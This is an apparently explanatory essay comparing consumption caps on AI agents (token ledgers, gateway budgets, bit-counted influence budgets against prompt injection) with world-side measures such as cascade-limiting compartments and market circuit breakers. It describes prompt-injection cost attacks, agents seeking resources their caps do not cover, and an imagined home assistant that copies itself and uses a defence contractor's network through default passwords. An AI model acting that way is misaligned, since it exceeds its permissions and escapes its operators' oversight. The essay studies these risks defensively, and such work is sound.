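# Reducing the world's sensitivity to AI actions instead of capping what AI systems consume

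## What amplification is and the two ways to limit it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision. It runs code, sends messages, buys services and operates other software. How much damage it can do, by mistake or on purpose, depends partly on the resources it can use and partly on how strongly its surroundings react to what it does. The second factor is familiar to power engineers. In August 2003 a few power lines in Ohio sagged into tree branches, and the failures that followed caused a blackout across eight American states and two Canadian provinces. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2004) puts the population of the affected area at 50 million. The size of that blackout was mostly due to the state of the grid and had very little to do with the size of the first fault.

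There are two ways to limit what an agent can do. The first is to restrict the agent by giving it less computing power, less money and fewer permissions. The second, which is much older than AI, is to change markets, power grids, software and access to dangerous knowledge so that a small action has a small effect, whoever takes it.

### The terms and a basic inequality

*Impact* is the size of the change, here mainly the harm, that an action causes in the world. If a hiker drops a match and a hillside burns, the impact is the burnt hillside. *Amplification* is the ratio of that impact to the resources spent on the action. It is enormous for a match dropped in dry grass and close to zero for the same match on wet pavement. The dry grass is a *leverage point*, a place where a small action has a disproportionately large effect. The term comes from systems analysis. In *Leverage Points*, Donella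 Meadows described leverage points as places where "a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything".

A *consumption cap* is an enforced limit on what an AI system may use, much as a prepaid phone card stops calls when the credit runs out. In *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), an agent's sample budgets are 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of work and five dollars of external cost. The paper opens with a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. They ran unnoticed for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill for the team that had deployed them. A cap of a few hundred dollars would have stopped them early.

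A *world-side measure* is a change to markets, infrastructure, software or access to knowledge that lowers amplification. Seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags similarly reduced the harm caused by car crashes. According to the essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars got no slower. Speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving also contributed, so these safety features account for only part of the fall.

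These terms fit into one line of arithmetic. Let C be what an agent consumes and I the impact it causes, and suppose that for every action open to the agent

I ≤ G × C

where G is the highest amplification anywhere within its reach. If a cap holds C to at most B, then

I ≤ G × B.

With a budget of $5 and a G of 1,000, the agent can do at most $5,000 of harm. In theory, cutting the budget to five cents and cutting G to 10 are equivalent, since either lowers that limit to $50.

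A cap would have been enough in the case of the $47,000 bill, because the harm was the spending itself, so G was 1. When G is in the millions, a cap low enough to prevent serious harm also prevents the agent from doing its job. A cap also applies only to the systems that have one. A thousand agents with a budget of B each can together do harm of up to 1,000 × G × B, and an agent whose operator ignores caps has no budget limit. Lowering G reduces the harm that any of these agents can do. But G is a maximum, so a defender who fixes ninety-nine leverage points and misses the worst one has not lowered G, at least against an agent that can find it.

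### Where the inequality fails

The inequality assumes a finite G, which many systems don't have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic example in 1978, and *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) revisits it. A hundred people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first person throws a stone, the second joins, and each new rioter prompts one more to join until all hundred are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter needed two instead, nobody would follow the first, so a small change in one person's threshold would reduce the number of rioters from a hundred to one.

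In symbols, suppose a system collapses, at a loss of M, once its total load passes some level, and let d be the gap between the present load and that level. An agent that adds a push of size d causes a loss of M, so the amplification is M/d. If d could never fall below some known floor, G would be M divided by that floor and the inequality would still hold. But d depends on what everybody else is doing. On a hot afternoon or in a volatile market, d may be arbitrarily close to zero, so M/d has no upper bound. Shrinking the agent's budget does not help, because any budget above zero may be enough to cause the collapse.

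What remains true is that I ≤ M. The loss cannot exceed the size of the compartment, meaning the part of the system that a failure starting inside it cannot leave. (An agent that can reach k compartments can cause the loss k times over, so M bounds the harm per compartment and not the harm per agent.)

There is a precise account of when a network is in this condition. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, work with a model by Duncan Watts in which each node of a network fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours has failed. Call a node vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. For a node with k neighbours that happens when its threshold is 1/k or less, and F(1/k) denotes the probability of this. Following a random link leads to a node with k neighbours with probability k·p_k/z,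 where p_k is the share of such nodes and z the average number of neighbours. If that node is vulnerable, it passes the failure on to its other k − 1 links. Adding up over all k gives

κ = (1/z) Σ k(k − 1) p_k F(1/k),

the average number of onward transmissions per vulnerable node. When κ exceeds 1, a seed that makes up a vanishingly small fraction of the network can, with some probability, set off a cascade through a substantial part of it. Double the network and the seed can stay as it was while the cascade doubles, so impact per unit of push has no ceiling. The condition shows only that such a cascade is possible. Neither its probability nor its final size follows from κ.

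Real thresholds are fuzzier than this. When Macy and Evtushenko let each member of Granovetter's crowd act with a small random error, about 3% on average in one of their settings, most of the sensitivity to a single person disappeared. But the randomness also sometimes made crowds without an instigator start by themselves, so it would be rash to rely on noise for a bound.

### How failures spread

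Below the threshold there is something to calculate. The 2004 paper by Dobson and colleagues approximates a blackout by a branching process, in which each failure causes λ further failures on average, much as each case of a disease causes a certain number of new cases. One trigger then leads to λ failures at the next stage, λ² at the stage after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the total including the trigger is

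1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

A λ of 0.9 gives ten failures per trigger, and a λ of 0.5 gives two. Lowering λ helps most when it is close to 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total from ten to five, while going from 0.5 to 0.4 only lowers it from two to about 1.7. When λ is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, and the cascade can grow until it runs out of components. If a dollar buys at most a triggers and each failure has impact h, the expected impact per dollar is at most a·h/(1 − λ), which is an averaged form of G.

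An average does not cap the size of any single cascade. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, as Dobson and colleagues assume, then at λ = 0.9 four triggers in ten cause nothing further, but about one in sixty sets off a hundred failures or more. At λ = 0.5 a cascade of a hundred is practically impossible, but about one trigger in seventy still brings down ten components or more, five times the mean. At λ = 1 the tail is very heavy, so doubling the size of a cascade divides its probability by only about 2.8. North American blackouts between 1984 and 1998 show roughly this kind of tail.

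A second difficulty is that λ can change. In one worked example, a thousand identical components carry random loads, and each trial starts with the same tiny disturbance. When the average load is 60% of the breaking point, λ is 0.5 and cascades stay small. At 80%, λ reaches 1. At 90%, the disturbance brings down all thousand components in four out of five trials.

Measurements on a real grid show the same instability. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) uses fourteen years of records from a North American utility with 614 lines. It sorts 10,942 automatic line outages into 6,687 cascades by timing. A gap of an hour starts a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation within one. Most of the cascades (84%) ended with the first generation. Over the whole record λ was 0.28, which by the formula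 means about 1.4 failures per trigger, but it was 0.55 in cascades where bad weather was among the causes and 0.13 in the rest. Part of this difference is an artefact, because a storm knocks out lines independently of one another and the method counts those outages as propagation, but a bound still has to hold in storms.

Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, also found in the same data that the further a cascade had run, the more likely it was to continue. About 16% of cascades got past the first generation. If the chance of continuing had stayed at 16%, fewer than one cascade in ten million would have had ten generations. The distribution Dobson fitted to the data puts cascades of that length at 0.5% of all cascades and 3.7% of those during storms.

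A guarantee, meaning a bound that follows from stated assumptions, needs a different kind of condition. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) gives one for networks in which each member has its own breaking point and each link its own strength. The paper is about how misconduct spreads through institutions, but the mathematics does not depend on that. The condition compares the sum of the k strongest influences on each member with the pressure that member can still absorb. If the sum is below that margin for every member, no group of k initial failures can make another member fail. If it reaches the margin for even one member, some group of k can. This test is exact, but it requires knowing every link strength and every margin. An engineer may have that information for a small control network, but nobody has it for a stock market.

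### Four kinds of world-side measure

The models can help identify where to intervene. Something first has to fail, and the failure then spreads at a rate λ until it reaches the edge of its compartment. This takes time, during which somebody may notice.

One kind of measure therefore raises the trigger threshold, so that it takes a larger disturbance to cause the first failure, as when a bank requires a second signature on large transfers. High thresholds make system-wide cascades very rare in the standard network model, according to the review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025). The effect also depends heavily on whose threshold goes up. Harris and Topaz compare two groups of ten people. In one, the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 9; in the other, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9. Both groups average 4.5. The cascade spreads through the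 whole first group, one person at a time, but stops at five people in the second because nobody there has a threshold between 0 and 9. Raising every threshold a little may therefore achieve less than creating one wide gap between thresholds.

Another kind reduces propagation, through spare capacity or weaker links between components. Dobson and Newman (2017), in *Cascading blackout overall structure and some implications for sampling and mitigation*, recommend working on both the initiating events and their propagation. But removing links from a dense network can make cascades easier to start. A failure cannot spread far when there are very few links, and each node's healthy neighbours support it when there are very many, but cascades start easily in the range between. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal add that if extremely fragile nodes are common enough, more links make cascades easier however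 dense the network already is.

Lowering propagation also has a drawback. On a power grid, keeping λ safely below 1 means carrying less electricity, as Dobson and colleagues pointed out in 2004. Harris and Topaz find a similar conflict in institutions, whose members must respond to one another for the institution to function, even though this responsiveness alone can use up the weakest member's margin.

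Shrinking compartments lowers M, as bulkheads do in a ship and size limits do in a power grid. Only this kind of measure still gives a bound when no finite G exists, because the bound requires the compartment walls to hold but doesn't require knowing λ or the distance to the threshold.

The remaining kind slows events down so that people can react. Suppose λ is 2, well past the danger point, and people need ten minutes to step in. If each generation of failures takes one minute, ten generations pass and 1,023 components fail. If each generation takes five minutes, only three fail. According to Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, grid operators usually complete their actions within an hour and automatic protection acts within a minute, so a cascade that ends in a few minutes leaves operators no time to step in.

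### Two precedents

Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who had earlier argued that complex technologies produce accidents as a matter of course, made the case for smaller compartments in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007). Governments prepare for disasters, respond to them and try to prevent them, but they leave the target as large as it was. Perrow proposed shrinking it by reducing concentrations of energy (especially explosive and toxic substances), of populations in risky places, and of economic and political power. One of his examples is the ninety-ton tank car of chlorine, which travels through American cities daily. A tornado, an accident or a bomb could release the gas and endanger up to seven million people. Stockton (2007), reviewing the book for *Homeland Security Affairs*, explained that reducing this target would mean routing the trains around large cities and putting less chlorine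 in each shipment. The federal plan for freight rail at the time included neither step and relied on secure storage and faster transit. Stockton expected strong opposition because the proposals require regulation that the affected industries had long resisted.

A reviewer for American Scientist (2008) raised the more basic objection that lower density only moves vulnerability to other places, other people or later years. This may well be right about average losses. Ten towns of 100,000 people, each with the same yearly chance of a flood as one city of a million, lose as much in the long run. But the worst single flood is a tenth the size, provided the towns do not flood together, and a bound on impact is meant to limit the worst case. Perrow himself conceded that the size of the target is irrelevant against epidemics and against terrorists with biological or radiological weapons, and this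 limit matters more for AI. Pathogens can spread between compartments, and so can a dangerous recipe once somebody has published it.

The other precedent concerns AI directly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that modify AI capabilities from measures that adapt society to them. Modifying capabilities changes which AI systems exist and who can use them, while adaptation takes both as given and reduces the resulting harm. The paper borrows the distinction from climate policy, where cutting emissions is a separate task from building flood defences.

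The framework follows a chain of events: developers build a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation applies to the last three links. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more expensive, *defence* keeps the use from causing the initial harm, and *remedy* limits the damage after that harm. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The company can make staff contact details hard to find (avoidance). It can train employees to recognise such emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer of stolen files cannot trust them (remedy).

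Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for shifting effort towards adaptation. Restrictions on capabilities block good uses along with bad ones. Small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model if they have its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The number of developers to restrict also keeps growing, because training keeps getting cheaper. OpenAI's early large language model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

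Their categories differ slightly from the split between consumption caps and world-side measures. They treat limiting an AI system's access to key resources as avoidance, which is a form of adaptation, whereas here it is a consumption cap. Defence and remedy match world-side measures more closely. Their goal also differs, because they define adaptation as reducing the *expected* negative impact of AI. That is an average, and the branching model shows how far an average can be from a bound. They also don't claim that any particular measure on their list works. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described efforts of this kind as "uneven and largely untested", with little concrete evidence on how most of them perform against AI.

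## Metering what an AI system consumes

Consumption caps have been tested. In 2026 three groups published working systems that meter an AI agent, and another group measured how well agents predict their own consumption. Together they establish fairly well that software can hold an agent to a budget. Most of this work does not examine how much harm an agent can do within its budget.

### Setting and enforcing a budget

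In Ye and Tan's proposed scheme, the operator writes a contract before the agent starts. It specifies the input and the expected output, the tools the agent may use, a budget for each resource, a time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the work early. A monitor then divides the amount used of each resource by its budget and takes the largest fraction as the agent's overall utilisation. An agent that has used 30,000 of its 100,000 tokens and 40 of its 50 outside calls is at 80%, because its calls are closest to running out. The contract ends when the agent meets the criteria, when any one budget or the time runs out, or when somebody cancels it.

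Soft enforcement puts the remaining budget into the agent's prompt and relies on the agent to stay within it. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which language models often overran tight budgets set this way. Under hard enforcement, a program outside the agent counts consumption after every action and halts the agent once a budget is exhausted, so the limit does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

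A model call's token count is available only when the call is over, so the monitor cannot stop a large call halfway. An agent can therefore start its last call just under budget and exceed the budget by almost the size of the largest possible call. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Exceeding a token budget is a nuisance, but if the action is a payment or the deletion of a database, counting it afterwards does not prevent the harm.

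An agent that delegates work to other agents must divide its own budget among them, usually after keeping 10–15% in reserve. In fifty research tasks, the allocations never added up to more than the parent budget. But this result covers only what the agents were allowed to spend, and the overrun to 56,000 tokens happened in the same tasks.

In the largest of the four experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems while another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds per problem. Without one, they had unlimited tokens and six rounds. The contract cut average consumption by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a drop that could be chance in a sample this small (p = 0.13) but may well be real. The token budget can have had almost no effect, since the average run under contract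 used only 7% of it. The limit on rounds and the notices in the prompt presumably produced the savings, largely by preventing a few extremely long runs. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the mean.

The other tests were smaller. On 50 logic puzzles, agents solved 70% with no extended reasoning and 30 seconds per puzzle, and 86% with moderate reasoning and 90 seconds. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts cut token use by 23% with no measurable loss of quality. One agent without a contract got stuck in a loop evaluating its work and never submitted anything.

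### A ledger with no fresh starts

A cap does little if an agent can get a new budget by crashing and restarting. Attackers can also exploit an agent's persistence by planting huge documents or false error messages in the data it reads, so that it wastes its owner's tokens. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such attacks raised the cost of a query up to 658-fold.

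The defence routes every model call and tool call through a gateway, a program that holds the access credentials so that the agent cannot bypass it. Before each model call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the input and the longest allowed answer. Afterwards, it releases the tokens the call did not use. Suppose a subtask has 20,000 tokens left, and the next call has 6,000 tokens of input and an answer limit of 4,000. The gateway reserves 10,000, the call uses 7,000, and 13,000 remain. The gateway would block a call that needed a reservation of 25,000. This prevents calls from overshooting the budget, provided the model provider enforces the answer limit.

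Each subtask receives its ordinary budget once, based on what similar tasks consumed in normal operation. The budget belongs to the subtask and not to the agent, so retries, restarts, new plans and new names bring no new tokens. A separate recovery pool, fixed at the start and shared by the whole task, pays for a limited number of attempts to resume after an interruption. At every moment

H = spent + reserved + unspent,

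where H is the total cap and the unspent part includes the recovery pool. Consumption therefore cannot exceed H.

On ordinary customer-service tasks, the ledger changed total token use by less than 2%. Success stayed at 76% with one model and rose from 83% to 86% with another. Under attack, the results depended on the type of attack. When the attacker inflated a tool's output to 512 kilobytes, an agent without the ledger used 912,800 tokens. The ledger cut that by 77% and lowered success by 3 percentage points. When the attacker repeatedly planted text that stayed in the agent's working context, the ledger reduced token use by 22.5% at the highest intensity, but success was 43% with the ledger and 57% without it. Against false error messages, the ledger reduced token use by 5%.

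Under the three attacks, the agent completed 21% to 31% of tasks without the recovery pool and 55% to 64% with it. If a cap simply stops the agent, an attacker can easily sabotage the task by making the agent reach the cap.

The guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway and that no call bypasses it. Chen and colleagues also exclude side effects that the system cannot observe.

### Whether agents can predict their own spending

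Budgets would be easier to set if agents could estimate what a task will take. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *BAGEN* with five language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, research questions, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers first recorded each agent working without a budget. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model either to estimate a range for its remaining spending or to say that it could no longer finish within a given budget.

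All five models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, underestimates outnumbered overestimates. In runs that ended in failure, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and most of the warnings came in the last fifth of the run. Success at the tasks correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates (about 0.35).

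The warnings were still useful. Stopping a run at the first verdict of "impossible" saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Training also helped a small model tell feasible tasks from impossible ones, raising its accuracy from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training, however, its estimated ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Agents like these can save their owners money, but enforcing a strict limit requires an outside monitor.

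### Budgets counted in bits

Tokens and dollars measure what an agent uses. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that meters how much an outsider can influence what the agent does. The threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. In Trident, the model that plans the work never receives untrusted text. A separate model with no permissions reads the text and responds to the planner's queries with answers from fixed lists. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among k options counts as log₂ k bits, so picking one of three known vendors counts as about 1.58 bits.

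The administrator sets an influence budget β for these answers and a feedback budget σ for signals of success or failure that the attacker might affect. Each bit at most doubles the number of ways the run can go, so the attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

observable courses of action. With β = 3 and σ = 2 there are 32. A computer-checked proof supports this bound, which does not depend on any of the language models behaving well.

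Budgets that allow useful work still permit an enormous number of courses of action. On a benchmark of 45 tasks whose plans mostly depend on untrusted text, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even the lower figures, which total 24 bits, allow 2²⁴ courses of action, or about 17 million. Capping each budget at 32 bits would have reduced the share of tasks completed under attack by about 5 percentage points with one model and by 8 to 15 points with three others. This estimate comes from replaying recorded runs, and an agent that knew about the cap might have planned differently. Separate caps for the two budgets, set to cover 95% of the successful runs without an attack, would have reduced that share by 1 to 5 points. Depending on the model, these caps were 39 to 88 bits of influence and 10 to 23 bits of feedback.

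In the actual runs, the budgets were too high to matter. The system's good record against attacks came from keeping raw text away from the planner, restricting which actions were permitted and asking the user for approval. Limiting the number of possible courses of action also does not limit how bad the worst one is, because one bit is enough to select a harmful action if the rules permit it.

### The case for caps

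Caps have some advantages over trying to limit impact directly. Consumption is easy to count because tokens, calls and dollars are logged as the agent uses them, while harm may take months to emerge and people may disagree about its size. Limits also have to apply in only a few places. As Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, the most advanced models are so expensive to train that a small number of companies typically develop them. Those companies already meter their customers in order to bill them.

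A cap also works whatever the agent's goal is. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes this argument under the name "hard resource constraint". An agent by definition acts in ways that promote some goal, and pursuing a goal takes resources. A vending-machine agent needs stock, some businesses need a licence, and every agent needs computing power to run. Whoever controls these resources therefore has leverage over the agent without needing to know its goal or assume that it fears anything. Arbel and colleagues use the argument to propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents and owned by people, whose property a court could take after a harm, but the argument supports consumption caps equally well.

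Capping what an AI agent consumes gives it a reason to look for resources elsewhere. If more computing power helps with almost any goal, a competent agent will find it useful to acquire some the cap doesn't cover.

Probably the best argument for caps is that an agent has to find a leverage point before it can use it. If the search costs s, the action itself costs a and the resulting loss is M, then the amplification is M/(s + a), and an agent with a budget below s + a cannot cause the loss. For example, if a software flaw costs $10,000 to find and $1 to exploit, an agent with $500 cannot use it. This protection weakens as search gets cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised a hardened test network with no active defenders at a median cost of $168. The search cost also stops protecting against other agents once somebody publishes the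 flaw, because they then pay only a.

### The same $200 in two systems

In an example with invented figures, an agent has a budget of $200 and can disable a computer for $10, and each failed computer costs its owner $1,000. The agent can disable 20 computers directly. The total damage also depends on λ, the rate at which failures spread, because each attack leads to 1/(1 − λ) failures on average. The same arithmetic applies to other figures.

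| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Failures per trigger | 1.25 | 20 |
| Failures from 20 triggers | 25 | 400 |
| Expected harm | $25,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected harm per dollar spent | $125 | $2,000 |
| Budget that keeps expected harm at $25,000 | $200 | $12.50 |

The meter reads $200 in both cases. The operator would have to cut the budget to $12.50 to reduce expected harm in the tightly coupled system to $25,000, and $12.50 pays for one trigger and probably not much useful work.

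The worst cases are further apart. If the loosely coupled computers are in compartments of ten, 20 triggers can bring down at most 200 of them, a loss of $200,000. If the tightly coupled network has 10,000 computers and no compartments, and λ rises to 1 on a busy day, a single $10 trigger may bring down all of them, a loss of $10 million. Only a budget below $10 rules that out.

### How consumption escapes the meter

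Even accurate metering can miss a consequential action. In Chen and colleagues' ledger, a tool call that involves no language model uses no tokens. Separate limits cover the number, duration and output size of such calls, but a bank transfer is one call whether it moves $10 or $10 million. A cap on money would limit the transfer, but it would not stop a system from deleting a backup or publishing a password.

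Metering also requires knowing whose consumption to count. Agents inside one system can share a parent budget, so an agent that takes a new name need not get more tokens, but an operator who opens ten accounts with different providers has ten budgets. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined household in 2030. A home assistant, asked to speed up the internet connection, creates seventeen copies of itself and enlists models from other companies. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised what. Arbel and colleagues want digital credentials to link every action to a registered company with human owners. That would make it easier to add up consumption across accounts, but they expect voluntary adoption will not be enough.

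In the same story, the agents speed up the connection by using nearby networks with default passwords, including a defence contractor's. This would not show up in the household's budget. A budget would also miss the resources used by an agent that runs on stolen cloud credentials or persuades people to work for it unpaid, because those resources are billed to someone else or to nobody.

When people run freely downloadable models on their own hardware, there is no provider between the user and the model. These models can also make up for being weaker by computing for longer. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The more an agent's ability depends on computation at the time of use, the more a cap on that computation would restrict it, but only where somebody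 can impose one.

A fixed cap also protects less over time. Goemans and colleagues describe several ways a system can improve while the underlying model stays the same. Better software around the model, such as tools and ways of coordinating several agents, is often inexpensive to build, and the method spreads freely once known. If new software finds the same security flaw with a tenth of the tokens, the same budget allows ten times as much searching. Restricted assets, such as classified data on software flaws, can have a similar effect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would have. An operator would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same protection.

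### Limits on agency and capability

Other proposals restrict what kind of system may exist or operate, but not how much it may consume. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose ceilings on agency, which they treat as separate from intelligence. They divide agency into how rigidly a system keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight and how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles. They would measure each of these from the model's internal activity and adjust it with a "slider" that shifts that activity. Regulators could then set an absolute ceiling for all developers and lower limits for sensitive industries. A ceiling on persistence might make consumption caps more reliable, because an agent that gives up easily should be less likely to look for a way around its budget. Boddy and Joseph have not tested any of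 this.

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on capability itself. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each further step, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week earlier, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, had reported that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the first token of a test text a probability of p₁, the next a probability of p₂ and so on up to the Nth, then

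perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could make a model worse at predicting the test text without making it less useful. Kaplan also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Such training can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its text prediction.

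A capability limit might keep an AI system from finding some leverage points, but it leaves them in place for any person or system outside the agreement. Like a fixed budget, it also becomes less effective when the software around a model improves, because a model at the agreed limit can become more capable while its perplexity stays the same.

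## Market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 22.6%. Many people thought that program trading, in which computers send orders for whole baskets of shares, had made the crash worse. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady recommended trading halts, and American exchanges introduced them in 1988. By 2016, more than thirty countries had halts, price limits or something similar, according to *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017).

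### How forced selling feeds on itself

Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $25 million of its own money and $75 million of borrowed money. Its lenders insist that its holdings never exceed four times its own money. If prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $20 million. It may now hold only $80 million of shares, so it has to sell $15 million. In general, if L is the ratio of holdings to own money, the fund has to sell L − 1 times what it lost.

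These sales lower prices further and force another round. Let leveraged funds own a fraction q of the market, and suppose that selling 1% of the market lowers prices by m%. A first fall of x% then forces sales of q(L − 1)x% of the market, which lower prices by another m·q(L − 1)x%. Each round is therefore

λ = m·q·(L − 1)

times as large as the last, and the total fall is x/(1 − λ), as in the branching model of blackouts. With q at 10%, L at 4 and m at 2, λ is 0.6 and a 2% fall grows to 5%. If nervous buyers withdraw and m rises to 3, λ is 0.9 and the same 2% grows to 20%. (The figures are invented, and the formula is only approximate for large falls.)

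A halt mainly affects m. It gives people time to find out why prices are falling and buyers with cash time to arrive, so the next forced sale should move prices less. It doesn't change q or L. When trading resumes, the funds owe as much as before and still have to sell, unless they have found cash in the meantime. A halt therefore belongs mostly to the kind of world-side measure that slows events down, one of the four kinds.

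### The rules

Market-wide circuit breakers compare an index with its closing level on the previous day. The United States uses the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, and South Korea uses the KOSPI, which covers its main stock market. China used the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, for four days in January 2016.

| | First halt | Second halt | Market closes for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
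| United States | −7%, 15 minutes | −13%, 15 minutes | −20% |
| South Korea | −8%, 20 minutes | −15%, 20 minutes | −20% |
| China, January 2016 | −5%, 15 minutes | none | −7% |

In Korea, trading halts only if the index stays beyond the limit for a full minute (NewsTomato, *KOSPI circuit breaker after 8% plunge, the eighth this year*, 2026). During the halt, traders can cancel orders but cannot enter new ones (Sung, *KOSPI and KOSDAQ circuit breakers after US inflation shock*, 2026). For ten minutes after the halt, the exchange collects orders and matches them all at a single price, so the first seller to react gains no advantage.

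The American thresholds used to be much tighter. Until the late 1990s the exchanges set them in Dow points, so each threshold became a smaller percentage as the index rose. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 350 points, or 4.54%, stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index had reached the second limit of 550 points, which closed the market for the day. Prices steadied the next day. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the limits much further apart.

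A separate American rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, applies to individual shares. For most large companies, it prohibits trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose a third of its value in a day if it falls gradually. Under Hong Kong's gentler version, a major share that moves too far from its price five minutes earlier can still trade, but only within a fixed range for the next five minutes (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*).

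Korea also has the *sidecar*, a five-minute pause that applies only to program trading. It is meant to break the link between shares and index futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index. If futures fall below the value of the underlying shares, trading programs buy the futures and sell the shares, which spreads the fall to the share market. A sidecar starts when futures on the KOSPI 200 index have moved by at least 5% for one minute. It suspends program orders in the direction of the move, but individual investors can still trade shares and everybody can still trade futures. The United States had its own sidecar from 1988 but abolished it in 1999, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that halts could interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what shares are worth.

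### Five seconds in May 2010

The best evidence that a halt can stop a crash probably comes from a very short halt on 6 May 2010. That afternoon, a large American fund set a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. A joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructed what happened. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

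At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised and then recovered. No news that afternoon justified such a sudden drop. The market had temporarily run out of buyers, and five seconds is a long time for trading software. The timing and the mechanism are both consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, though one case cannot prove it.

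The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few traded for one cent because the automated traders who normally bid for them had withdrawn. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because its threshold was then 10% and the Dow's fall stopped at about 9%. Regulators introduced pauses for single shares within weeks and later replaced them with the moving price bands.

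### Why traders sell before a halt

If traders expect a halt, they may sell early to avoid being locked in. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, because the price seems drawn to the threshold that triggers the halt. Chen, Petukhov and Wang showed in 2017 that it can arise even among calm and well-informed investors.

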